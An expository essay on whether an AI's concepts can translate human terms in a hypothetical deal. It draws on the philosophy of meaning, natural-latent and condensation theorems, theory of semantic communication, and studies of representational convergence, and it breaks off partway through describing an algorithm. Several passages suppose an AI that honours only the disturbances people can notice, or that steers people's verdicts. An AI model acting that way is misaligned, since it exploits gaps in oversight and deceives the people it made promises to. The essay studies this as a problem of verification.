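Strange concepts need not block translation. In *Dividing reality*, Hirsch (1993) asks why it seems reasonable to divide the world in the ordinary ways and not in others. *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of the book, describes one of his invented languages, Gricular, which has no word for green things or for circular things. It has "gricular" for anything green or circular, "grincular" for anything green or not circular, and "ngricular" for anything circular or not green. A thing that is both gricular and grincular must be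 green, because otherwise it would be both circular and not circular. A thing that is both gricular and ngricular must be circular. So speakers of Gricular can say everything that English speakers can say about these things, but at greater length.

Lewis offered a reason why the word "green" means green and not grue. In work from the 1980s, he argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a perfectly natural property are objectively alike, and physicists try to list these properties. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On his account, the correct interpretation of a language has to fit what its speakers say and also assign their words fairly natural properties where it can. Green and grue fit past uses of "green" equally well, but green is more natural, so that is what the word means. The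 same requirement rules out most of the proxy functions, since "partner of something asleep" is usually a much less natural property than "asleep".

Lewis's proposal would exclude a concept of disturbance that matched ours until year 500 and then reversed. It helps less with the teenagers' books, where "disturb" might mean causing unwelcome experiences, changing the course of a life, or interfering with choices. Defining any of these in terms of physics would take an enormously long definition, and there is no obvious reason to expect one to be much shorter than the others. The proposal is also about what words mean, so an AI could accept it completely and still plan with a strange concept of its own.

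### From Newton's mass to alien languages

Real concepts have changed in ways that nobody designed. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that old words apply to nature differently after a scientific revolution, so the old and new theories are "incommensurable". One of his examples was "mass". In Newton's theory, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by the body's velocity gives its momentum. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but relativistic mass gives momentum when multiplied by velocity. Relativistic mass is rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. It exceeds rest mass by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed and by a quarter at 60% of the speed of light.

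Not everyone sees a change of meaning here. Quine remarked that if physicists revised mechanics so that momentum was no longer proportional to velocity, people would probably call it a change of theory. Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) pointed out that Kuhn explains the old science well in modern language, which he could not do if translation failed completely.

Davidson went on to argue that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking. He assumed that two people have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that nobody could translate into each other. An alien language might count as having a scheme because it organises the world, but organising requires separate things to arrange, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet. A language that picks out the same things as ours is already partly translatable. It might instead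 count as having a scheme because it fits all possible experience, but for Davidson this only means that the scheme is true. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true and also untranslatable. His last premise is that we cannot understand truth in another language apart from translation, because to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to use a sentence of our own that means the same. If he is right, "true but untranslatable" has no clear meaning.

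The argument depends heavily on language. Chalmers allows for representations that are not much like sentences, such as a mouse's mental map of its surroundings, and these can still be right or wrong about the world. If an AI's machines worked, people could have good evidence that it represented something accurately long before they could say what that thing was.

Even if Davidson is right about total failure of translation, one untranslatable clause is enough to undermine the example deal. He accepts that a language may have predicates with no counterpart in another, and says that people can understand such local gaps because they can translate so much else. An AI could agree with people about dogs, electrons and wages but have no concept that matches "disturb". The shared concepts would then help people describe the gap but would not close it.

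Davidson's method of interpretation shows why it can be hard to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual use of a word. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and says "Look at that handsome yawl", he is more likely to be using "yawl" unusually than to have misjudged the position of a mast. We interpret people by assuming that they are right about most things, and then decide whether a surprising remark shows an odd belief or an odd use of words. Davidson thought that no evidence could force this decision. Suppose the AI flies drones over a city every night and reports no disturbance. If it doesn't know that the noise wakes people, telling it will fix the problem. If it knows and still reports no disturbance, it probably means something else by "disturbance", and more facts about sleep won't help.

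Translation can also work in one direction and fail in the other, a possibility that Davidson explicitly set aside. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund considers languages that differ from ours in basic structure as well as vocabulary. A mild case would be a language whose speakers say "Rabbiting here" and have no nouns for individual animals. Eklund argues that truly alien languages, if there are any, might represent aspects of the world that familiar languages can't. This need not be a problem for the deal's terms, since people wrote them and the AI only has to understand what people can express. But the AI might be unable to explain in human language how one of its plans works, and the signatories would then have to judge the plan by effects they could describe.

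The AI would also change over time. Small differences might add up between the AI that signs the deal and the AI of year 700 until people couldn't translate the later one directly, even if each version understood the one before it. Davidson discussed a similar imaginary case, in which people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people can't translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating at all. That casts doubt on the evidence for an untranslatable language, but it also gives people who depend on such a chain a reason to doubt its translations.

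### When the human concept has no answer

Unlike in the cases so far, the human side of the translation sometimes has no definite meaning for the AI to find or miss. *Verbal Disputes*, another paper by Chalmers, discusses a puzzle from the psychologist William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if this means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Making this distinction ends the disagreement. But if somebody had promised £10 to anyone who went round the squirrel, the distinction would not settle whether the man should be paid.

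Newton's word "mass" may have no single correct translation into the terms of relativistic physics. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that no fact made it refer to rest mass rather than relativistic mass, or the reverse. Newton used the word in two roles, and nothing he knew about could have shown him that a different quantity might fill each one.

"Disturb" also has more than one role. Builders working outside a bedroom at dawn cause unwelcome experiences and upset people's plans, and there is usually no need to say which is the disturbance. But the AI has to choose between its two ways of preventing advanced AI. The drones would annoy everybody but leave most lives much as they were, while the books would annoy nobody but leave a million people with different careers, friends and perhaps children. To disturb people "as little as possible", the AI has to decide which plan disturbs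 them less. It might also have to compare a slight annoyance to millions with the ruin of one person's life, and there is no agreed way to weigh one disturbance against the other.

An AI may be unable to tell which translation of a human concept is correct for either of two reasons. The first is that people would give a stable answer if they understood the case, but several translations fit everything the AI has learned so far. More evidence, or better reasoning about people, could then lead it to the right one. The second is that nothing settles the answer, whether people's past usage, their dispositions, the workings of their brains or the natural divisions of the world. A faithful translation has to preserve the extension of the human concept, and in this situation the extension has a gap. Greater intelligence helps a translator discover the facts that fix a meaning and reason from them,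 but it doesn't create more of them.

The best reply is that very few cases are really unsettled. People often have no verdict on a case only because they don't know enough. DeRosset discusses Pando, a stand of aspens in Utah with 47,000 trunks that share one root system and one set of genes. He has no intuition about whether Pando is one organism, but the biologist who described it had good reasons for counting it as one. An AI that knew people extremely well might similarly work out what they would say about the books after years of informed discussion. On this view, that verdict was already implicit in their concept, just as the novice's reaction to the odd coin was.

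This reply works when every reasonable way of informing and consulting people would lead to the same verdict, in which case the question only looked unsettled. But people might condemn the books if they first heard from a teenager whose life had changed, and accept them if they first spent a month under the drones. If the verdict depends on the order of the evidence, who presents it or when the discussion stops, even a perfect prediction gives the AI several verdicts. It would have to choose among the procedures, so it would still face the choice it was trying to avoid. A very capable AI might even steer people to whichever verdict it preferred.

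Intelligence would still be useful, because the AI could recognise that the case was unsettled and ask. The living could then decide what "disturb" should cover, or apply rules like those courts use for unclear terms, but they would be adding to the agreement rather than translating it. The AI might also find a third plan that was less disturbing than the other two on every reading of the word, just as "the Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true whichever quantity Newton meant by "mass". But the clause asks for the least disturbance possible, and the plan that causes the fewest unwelcome experiences will often not be the one that changes the fewest lives.

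## When a concept is guaranteed to translate

Quine's argument implies that two models can make identical predictions while having no concepts in common. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and look for exceptions. They prove that if one agent's concept meets certain conditions, any other agent in a broad class has the information needed to reconstruct it, whatever concepts that other agent uses. If the concept "human" met these conditions, people could know that a translation exists without first deciphering the AI's ontology.

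### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of coin flips or two regions of a gas. Both models give the same probability to every combination of observations, but their latent variables may be entirely different.

A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. To someone who knows its value, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂:

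P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A coin's bias mediates between two batches of flips. If Alice doesn't know the bias, 700 heads in a first batch of 1,000 will lead her to expect about 700 in the second. If she already knows the bias, the first batch won't change her forecast.

Λ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either one alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are any two calculations. The colour of the photographed bicycle is redundant over the patches of the picture.

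A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. A mediator has to contain enough information, but a redundant variable can't contain too much. X₁ itself always contains enough to mediate, and a constant, such as the number 7, is always redundant because it contains no information.

### The two theorems

According to the first theorem, a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is a redundant variable with the value "hot" or "cold". Suppose also that, given Bob's latent, Alice's has a 70% chance of being "hot". Then X₁ would indicate "hot" with a probability of 70%, and so would X₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, they would indicate different values 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. But they always indicate the same value, because each reveals Alice's latent. The chance of "hot" given Bob's latent must therefore be 0%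 or 100%, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The second theorem, on translation, assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows from the first theorem. A natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers.

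The "only if" half relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. Even without a theory, he could use X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

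A concept that isn't natural may still translate into a particular agent's ontology, but Alice can't count on that without knowing more about the agent. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they are the same concept under different labels.

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that allow for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, someone who knows the mediator has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

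### Coins and gases

In the worked example, Carol has a coin and starts by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is only nearly redundant, because the second batch usually reveals which side won in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then nearly a full bit.

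With a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. Guessing the majority from the bias would therefore be wrong at most 6% of the time. A more careful version of the proof halves the 0.12-bit bound, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

This makes the clause about replacing a coin if its bias exceeds 0.6 partly workable. After 1,000 flips, Bob can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so he can carry out the clause unless the bias is very close to 0.6. After ten flips, he can estimate it only to within about 0.3, so he often can't. The bias is nearly redundant over large batches but far from redundant over single flips, so whether a concept is natural depends on how one divides the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations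 into a few large ones, which also makes their error bounds much tighter.

Temperature works in the same way. The speed of one molecule is a poor guide to the temperature of a gas, but a cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their average energy determines the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. Any two such regions of a gas at equilibrium therefore give the same reading, which makes temperature redundant. Temperature also mediates between regions that are not too close together, because collisions erase any other information the regions share. Another agent's variables determine the temperature if they explain what distant regions have in common, however strange those variables are.

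The same reasoning applies to an agent's future theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new one explains all the interactions between them, then every natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. This is relevant to the worry that an AI's ontology might drift over 700 years until people could no longer translate it. For a natural latent, the intermediate steps don't matter, because the theorem applies directly to the AI's latest model.

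The theorems guarantee that the information is present, but not that the AI will use the concept itself. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that it often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it is useful to a system that can pass only a little information from one part of its model to another. It is also the largest redundant variable, which helps a system that has to reason well even when some of its inputs are missing or wrong.

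### Limits of the guarantee

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose it rains in each of two towns on half of all days, and their weather matches on three days in four. Rain in one town can occur with either rain or dry weather in the other, so any variable that can be determined from either town's weather alone must take the same value every day. A constant can't explain why the weather usually matches. A passing storm might explain it, but you can't tell for certain from one town's weather whether there was one. An exact natural latent exists only if some variable can be determined from either part alone and the two parts are independent once its value is known.

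The agents must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts and on the probabilities of what they will observe. They can disagree about everything else. But an AI far more capable than people will often predict the same observations better, and then the theorem as stated doesn't apply. To use it, people would have to find observations that both sides predict equally well.

In these theorems, "determines" means only that a calculation exists, not that anyone can finish it. For example, the product of two very large prime numbers determines the smaller one, but finding it may take longer than anyone can wait. The theorems are therefore consistent with the worry that a translation exists but is extremely long.

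The theorem also doesn't show which words refer to which latents, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents to work that out. Alice may have a natural latent that she calls "temperature", and Bob may have all the information he needs to calculate it, but he still has to find out that this is what her word refers to.

### The terms of the example deal

Nobody can write down full probability distributions for "human" or "disturb", so people have to judge which terms of the deal are close to natural.

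The measurements fit the theorem's conditions best. Two clocks in different cities each show how much time has passed, and their small errors are unrelated, so "1,000 years" qualifies easily. Mass qualifies almost as easily. An astronomer can work out the Sun's mass from the Earth's orbit or from Jupiter's, and once she knows it, the Earth's position this year gives her almost no information about Jupiter's. "Equal resources" is harder because the word "resources" is ambiguous. Mass and negentropy could both be natural latents, in which case both would translate, but the AI couldn't learn from the theorem which of them people meant to split.

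"Human" has a similar but worse problem. Nearly every cell in Alice's body contains her genome, so a cell from her cheek or her heel is enough to identify her species. The genome explains much of what the two cells have in common, though not the similarities due to her age or diet. An AI could therefore find a nearly natural latent close to "human", but that concept would include a lab dish of human cells and exclude a computer copy of someone's mind.

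Character and memory are another candidate. A feature of a system that lasts while everything else gets scrambled is approximately a natural latent between an early state and a late one. Alice's character lasts from one year to the next while most of her molecules change, so you could learn it from a week of her conversation this spring or from another week next spring. A concept based on this latent would include the computer copy. It might also include the low-power simulations that could replace everybody. And a person's character might not last through 1,000 years of self-improvement.

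An "advanced AI attempt" might be easy to recognise if nobody hides it. The staff, the computer chips and the budget would each reveal the purpose of a large public project. A secret project would try to make each of these look like part of weather forecasting or medical research. This redundancy would then fail in the cases the AI most needs to catch.

"Disturb" is easier to apply to one of the AI's two possible plans than to the other. Nightly drones would disturb sleepers all over the city, so someone could discover the problem by checking a few streets in either the north or the south. If the AI instead arranges what a million teenagers read, no one teenager's life would look unusual, but the effect might be visible in large groups. Suppose 2% of the teenagers would otherwise have entered the field, and the books reduce this to 1%. In each half of the million, the number would fall from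 about 10,000 to 5,000, so someone who knew the original rate could detect the change from either half. They would then know that the books changed people's careers, but they couldn't tell from the data, however it was grouped, whether that counts as a disturbance.

Separate witnesses and documents can each show that somebody made a promise. But whether the AI has kept it depends on all the terms other than "promise".

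### Condensation

A natural latent is one undivided variable that captures what several parts of the world have in common. People have many concepts at once, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of such concepts.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations is worth having if visitors ask about both fluids and animal populations, because otherwise the clerk would fetch the same mathematics twice.

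*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects the topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The example contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice.

Suppose the clerks file each word separately. Each word takes two bits, so a clerk must read four bits to answer a question about the first two words. Those two words contain only three bits of information between them, because they share a topic, and the clerk reads the topic twice. If the clerks put the topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, the same question takes three bits of reading, and every other question also takes as little reading as possible. The topic notebook needs the right tags, though. If they tag it with only the second and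 third words, a question about the first two takes four bits again.

Eisenstat calls a system of latents a perfect condensation if answering any set of questions takes the minimum amount of information. He proves that any two systems that come close to this minimum must approximately correspond. A concept in one system, together with the broader concepts that cover the same questions, can be recovered from the matching group in the other. Two agents might divide information differently between a broad concept and a narrow one, but the combined content would match.

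The condensation theorem covers more concepts than the natural latents theorem, including ones that concern a single part of the world, but it requires more of the agents. In the natural latents theorem, only Alice's concept has to be natural, and Bob can use any latent that mediates. In condensation, both sides have to organise what they know efficiently. An AI with limited resources has some reason to do so. It is less clear that people organise their knowledge this way, since a concept like "disturb" combines several ideas that usually occur together. If people's concepts are far from a good condensation, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will translate, however well the AI organises its own.

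*Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, describes how the match between concepts weakens under looser conditions. If both systems are nearly perfect and their concepts differ clearly in scope, each concept in one matches a single concept in the other. If only one system has clearly separate concepts, each of them corresponds to a group of concepts in the other. If neither does, each concept is still determined by a small set of the other system's concepts. This last result would still allow translation, since the AI could express "human" as a combination of several of its own concepts. The survey does not prove these results.

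It also says there are few natural examples. In the simplest one, an observer of a bag of biased dice sees only sums, each from rolls of two different dice. If every die contributes to enough sums, two good condensations will both recover the bias of each die. Ordinary scenes are harder. A picture of a tree has one latent for the position of the whole tree and others for its branches. A branch is big enough to help reveal where the tree is, so the concepts overlap in scale and the strongest result doesn't apply. "Disturb" probably has the same difficulty, since it can apply to a person, a family or a whole society, and each affects the others.

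Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores how much computation is required. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks rather artificial, although the results depend heavily on it. Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner applied its scoring rule to small language models but did not test whether two good systems agree.

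### Reaching a common language

Even if both sides have a concept, they still have to match a word to it. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, asked how a human and an extraterrestrial with no common language or background could do this.

Suppose the alien uses "left" for right, "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and so on throughout. The conversation may make perfect sense to both the human and the alien, and neither will ever detect the mistake. Juba and Sudan therefore defined success by whether the human gets what they want from the conversation, rather than by whether the two share meanings. In their model, the human has limited computing power and wants the answer to a problem too hard to solve alone. The alien is far more powerful and is helpful, in the sense that somebody who knew how to talk to it could always get the answer from it.

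The human then proceeds as follows.

1. List all the possible interpreters, which are programs that translate between the human's messages and the alien's.
2. Use the first interpreter to ask the question, and get an answer.
3. Test the answer with follow-up questions, some of them chosen at random, which a false answer is very unlikely to survive.
4. If the test fails, either the interpreter or the answer is wrong, so try again with the next candidate.

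Computer scientists already knew that a weak questioner can test answers in this way, even when the other party might lie, for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan proved that the human can get the right answer to any of them from any alien that is helpful and powerful enough. They also proved that no strategy works for harder problems, whose answers the human can't check. For any method the human might use, there is a helpful alien whose language makes the method fail.

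*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this from computational problems to goals of any kind. In its model, a user wants a server's help to achieve a goal, but neither knows the other's language. An imaginary referee watches everything relevant and decides whether the user has achieved the goal. The paper's central concept is sensing, the user's ability to tell what the referee would decide.

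Their example is a computer that has to print a picture without knowing which format the printer accepts. It can try every format and look at what comes out. They prove that if the user can sense progress with any server, it can reach its goal with every server that could have helped somebody. They also show that sensing is both necessary and sufficient for goals the user pursues only once, over a limited time. In a later overview, *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba calls this kind of sensing "inherently necessary" for a device to work with many others it was not designed for.

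### The cost of searching

The search could take far too long to be practical. If the right interpreter takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million candidates of that length. If it takes 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰, and a computer testing a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. A translation manual for a real language would be thousands of times longer than 100 bits. Juba and Sudan show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method avoids this exponential growth in every case.

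The user also searches by trial and error, acting on its current interpretation until evidence counts against it. Goldreich and colleagues consider this reasonable, because each false interpretation does limited damage and waiting for certainty would mean waiting forever. With a printer, the damage is some wasted paper. If an AI tested interpretations of "human" this way, a single wrong one could do irreversible damage.

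More detailed feedback would make the search much shorter. Suppose two parties have the same 1,000 natural latents and each has its own word for every one. The number of possible dictionaries is 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1, which has more than 2,500 digits. If the parties can only find out whether a whole dictionary is correct, they could not feasibly search them all. If they can test one word at a time, they need at most 1,000 attempts for the first word, 999 for the second, and about half a million altogether. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, found faster strategies for some simple goals and concluded that researchers should study richer kinds of feedback.

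Starting with something in common can also shorten the search. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) considers users and servers with similar expectations about each other, which lets the user try the most likely interpreters first. Juba and Vempala later proved that efficient users in this model depend on a common belief that fits all the servers they might meet. Natural latents are one possible source of this common ground, since they would give both sides a similar list of things worth naming.

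In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) describes how shared experience makes a concept easier to teach. Alice can teach Bob what an avocado is with a few examples or a short description, even if he has never seen one, because he has seen plenty of other fruit. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen a similar animal takes much longer, since she has to describe its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Formally, Alice sends a small "seed" and Bob reconstructs the rest from his own experience, provided they both use the same method of reconstruction. An AI that has read millions of complaints about noise may need only a small seed for "disturb", even if noise has never woken it. That seed may not be enough if the AI has to extend the concept to beings or situations unlike anything in human experience.

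### Translation from texts alone

All these methods need some response from the other side. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber, Kalai and colleagues, 2023) considers translators who have only recordings or texts, with no examples of the same message in both languages and no way to ask questions. They have to hope that a wrong translation will sooner or later produce something implausible.

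As a simplified example, suppose a billion wrong translators each turn one text in ten into obvious nonsense, independently of the others. The probability that a given wrong translator gets through 300 texts without producing nonsense is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, so almost certainly none of the billion would. Squaring the number of candidates would only double the number of texts needed, although someone would still have to check every candidate.

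Goldwasser and colleagues proved error bounds for two simplified models of language and tested them on artificial data. The errors shrink as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more in common. A complex language helps because it gives an incorrect translator more chances to produce nonsense. Common ground is necessary because translation depends on estimating what the other side might plausibly say.

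This is encouraging for people who want to translate an AI's internal representations, because those representations are certainly complex. It is less encouraging where the AI thinks about things that people don't know how to judge. The method also can't reject a wrong translation that always reads sensibly. If an AI took "disturb" to mean "disturb in a way that people notice", nearly every human sentence about disturbance would still make sense, because people seldom write about disturbances that nobody has noticed.

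### When nobody can observe whether the AI honours a term

In the terms used by Goldreich and colleagues, people are the user in the example deal and the AI is the server. The referee would see everything the AI does and apply each clause as people meant it. People can sense roughly what the referee would decide if the AI flies drones over their houses. The sensing condition fails if the AI quietly arranges which books their children read, because people can't tell what the referee would decide about that.

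Sensing can fail because the user lacks information that the referee has, or because the user lacks the computing power to use that information. The book example involves both problems. Nobody knows that the AI chose the books, and even if it handed over a complete record of every book it had placed, people would still have to work out what a million teenagers would otherwise have done with their lives.

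The other conditions could all hold. "Disturb" might have a faithful translation, and the AI might have found it and be entirely willing to help. But people would see the same things if the AI were avoiding only the disturbances they notice, so they could not find out which interpretation it was using, however much they tried and checked. The alien who swaps left and right is different because its mistake never affects whether the human gets what they want, whereas here the referee would accept one interpretation and reject the other. The deal also has a time limit, and people can make it only once, which resembles the case where Goldreich and colleagues show that sensing is necessary.

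An honest AI would face the same difficulty. It could adopt an interpretation of "disturb", act on it and wait for objections, but if nobody objected about the books, that would fit both interpretations equally well. It could learn more by describing the plan to people before carrying it out and asking what they think. People would then be judging the AI's description, so they would need a way to check that it was accurate and complete.

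## How far the concepts of current models match ours

The theorems on translation describe idealised agents, but researchers can also compare how existing AI models represent things. A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers give the input's position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where inputs that the network treats as alike are close together. Researchers can check whether two networks place the same inputs close together, even though nobody can read "human" or "disturb" directly off the numbers.

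Most of this research compares models with one another and not with people, and two models could resemble each other while both differ from us. Still, if very different models end up with the same concepts, this is some evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts, in which case people might have them too.

### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality. The hypothesis closely resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns existing networks, so researchers can test it.

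Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from. A larger model can also express more representations, which makes it more likely to find the best one. Finally, networks tend to settle on simple solutions that fit their data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which narrows the choice further. Huh and colleagues accepted that different senses record different things, which may limit convergence. For example, touch reveals the shape of a ball but not its colour.

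Their best-known test compares models that have seen only pictures with models that have read only text. It uses pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten others that the vision model places closest to it. They do the same for its caption, using the language model, and count how many of the ten match:

score = (neighbours in common) / 10

They then average the score over all the pictures. With about 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models would score around 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more.

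The scores were well above chance but not high. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one widely used pair of models, which means that a picture and its caption typically share one or two of their ten neighbours.

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of large models raise many similarity scores even if the models have nothing in common. Large models have more dimensions, and with enough dimensions and few samples, some will match by chance. They also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so for two models with 30 layers each, they pick the highest of 900 scores, which may be high only by chance.

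Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This shows what scores chance alone produces. If only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed some threshold τ, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

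Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Measures of the overall arrangement became much less correlated with capability, with one correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. So the better models agreed more about which things are near each other, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They add that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report evidence of convergence but can't prove it.

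Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the picture collection. In a small collection, the closest thing to a red sports car may be a car that looks quite different, and both models pick it because there is nothing better. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

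The score stayed steady if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always included the nearest 1% of items. Vision and language models therefore match on which items are cars, but they arrange the cars differently. Similarity rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. Six different language models ordered the items within a category in nearly the same way, so the fine detail wasn't just noise. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, where a tick perceives heat and a bat perceives echoes.

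An AI that learns about people mainly through its own instruments could share the coarse category "human" and still disagree with people about which unusual beings are most like typical humans. They might differ, for example, on how similar a computer copy of someone's mind is to the original.

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about local structure because they mean different things by "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which Koepke and colleagues count as coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) addresses this kind of conflict more generally. It argues that describing what two models share requires the whole set of criteria on which they match, and that the training procedure partly determines which criteria those are. For one simple type of network, it proves that the training procedure determines whether distances match between separate runs.

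*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence on similar internal structures is not enough to show that models represent the same thing. Suppose every picture of a wolf in a collection has snow in it. A network that detects wolves and a network that detects snow would group the pictures in the same way, and each picture would have the same neighbours in both. Only a picture of a wolf on grass would reveal the difference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the more modest view that embeddings do align across different kinds of data, but that this gives no reason to think they are approaching reality itself, because reality is not a representation, so representations could not turn into it.

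### More capable models

The AI in the example deal is likely to become much more capable after it makes its promise, so it matters whether similarity rises or falls with capability. In the 2024 results, it rose. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models, including many newer and stronger ones. On benchmarks of text prediction and common sense, the old trend partly continued, but on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to the vision model levelled off. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than guessing their average would have.

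They also found that the trend disappeared among a million pictures if they still counted only ten neighbours, but returned when they counted the nearest 1%. More capable language models therefore seem to match vision models more closely on broad categories, up to a point, but hardly more closely on finer distinctions. A better vision model might raise that limit, although the similarity levelled off against all four versions of the one they used.

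This evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, in Wentworth's reconstruction of Yudkowsky's argument, that mismatch grows as systems become more powerful. The tests measure how well models match other models, and all the models learned from data that people had collected. The tests don't cover a system that does its own experiments and invents its own physics.

### Matching concepts by their relations

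Even if two minds arrange their concepts similarly, somebody still has to work out which of their concepts correspond. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, showed that the arrangement alone can be enough to match them. They were answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that if the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to a person's other concepts, then two people whose beliefs differ at all can't share any concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky replied that the concepts need only correspond, as Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's even if John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds.

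The ABSURDIST algorithm starts with two lists of concepts and the distances between concepts within each list. For example, the distances could come from a German speaker and an English speaker who each rated how similar cats, dogs, lions, sharks and tortoises are. The algorithm has no dictionary to link the two lists.

1. Set up every possible pairing, such as "Katze" with "cat" and "Katze" with "shark", and give each a strength of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
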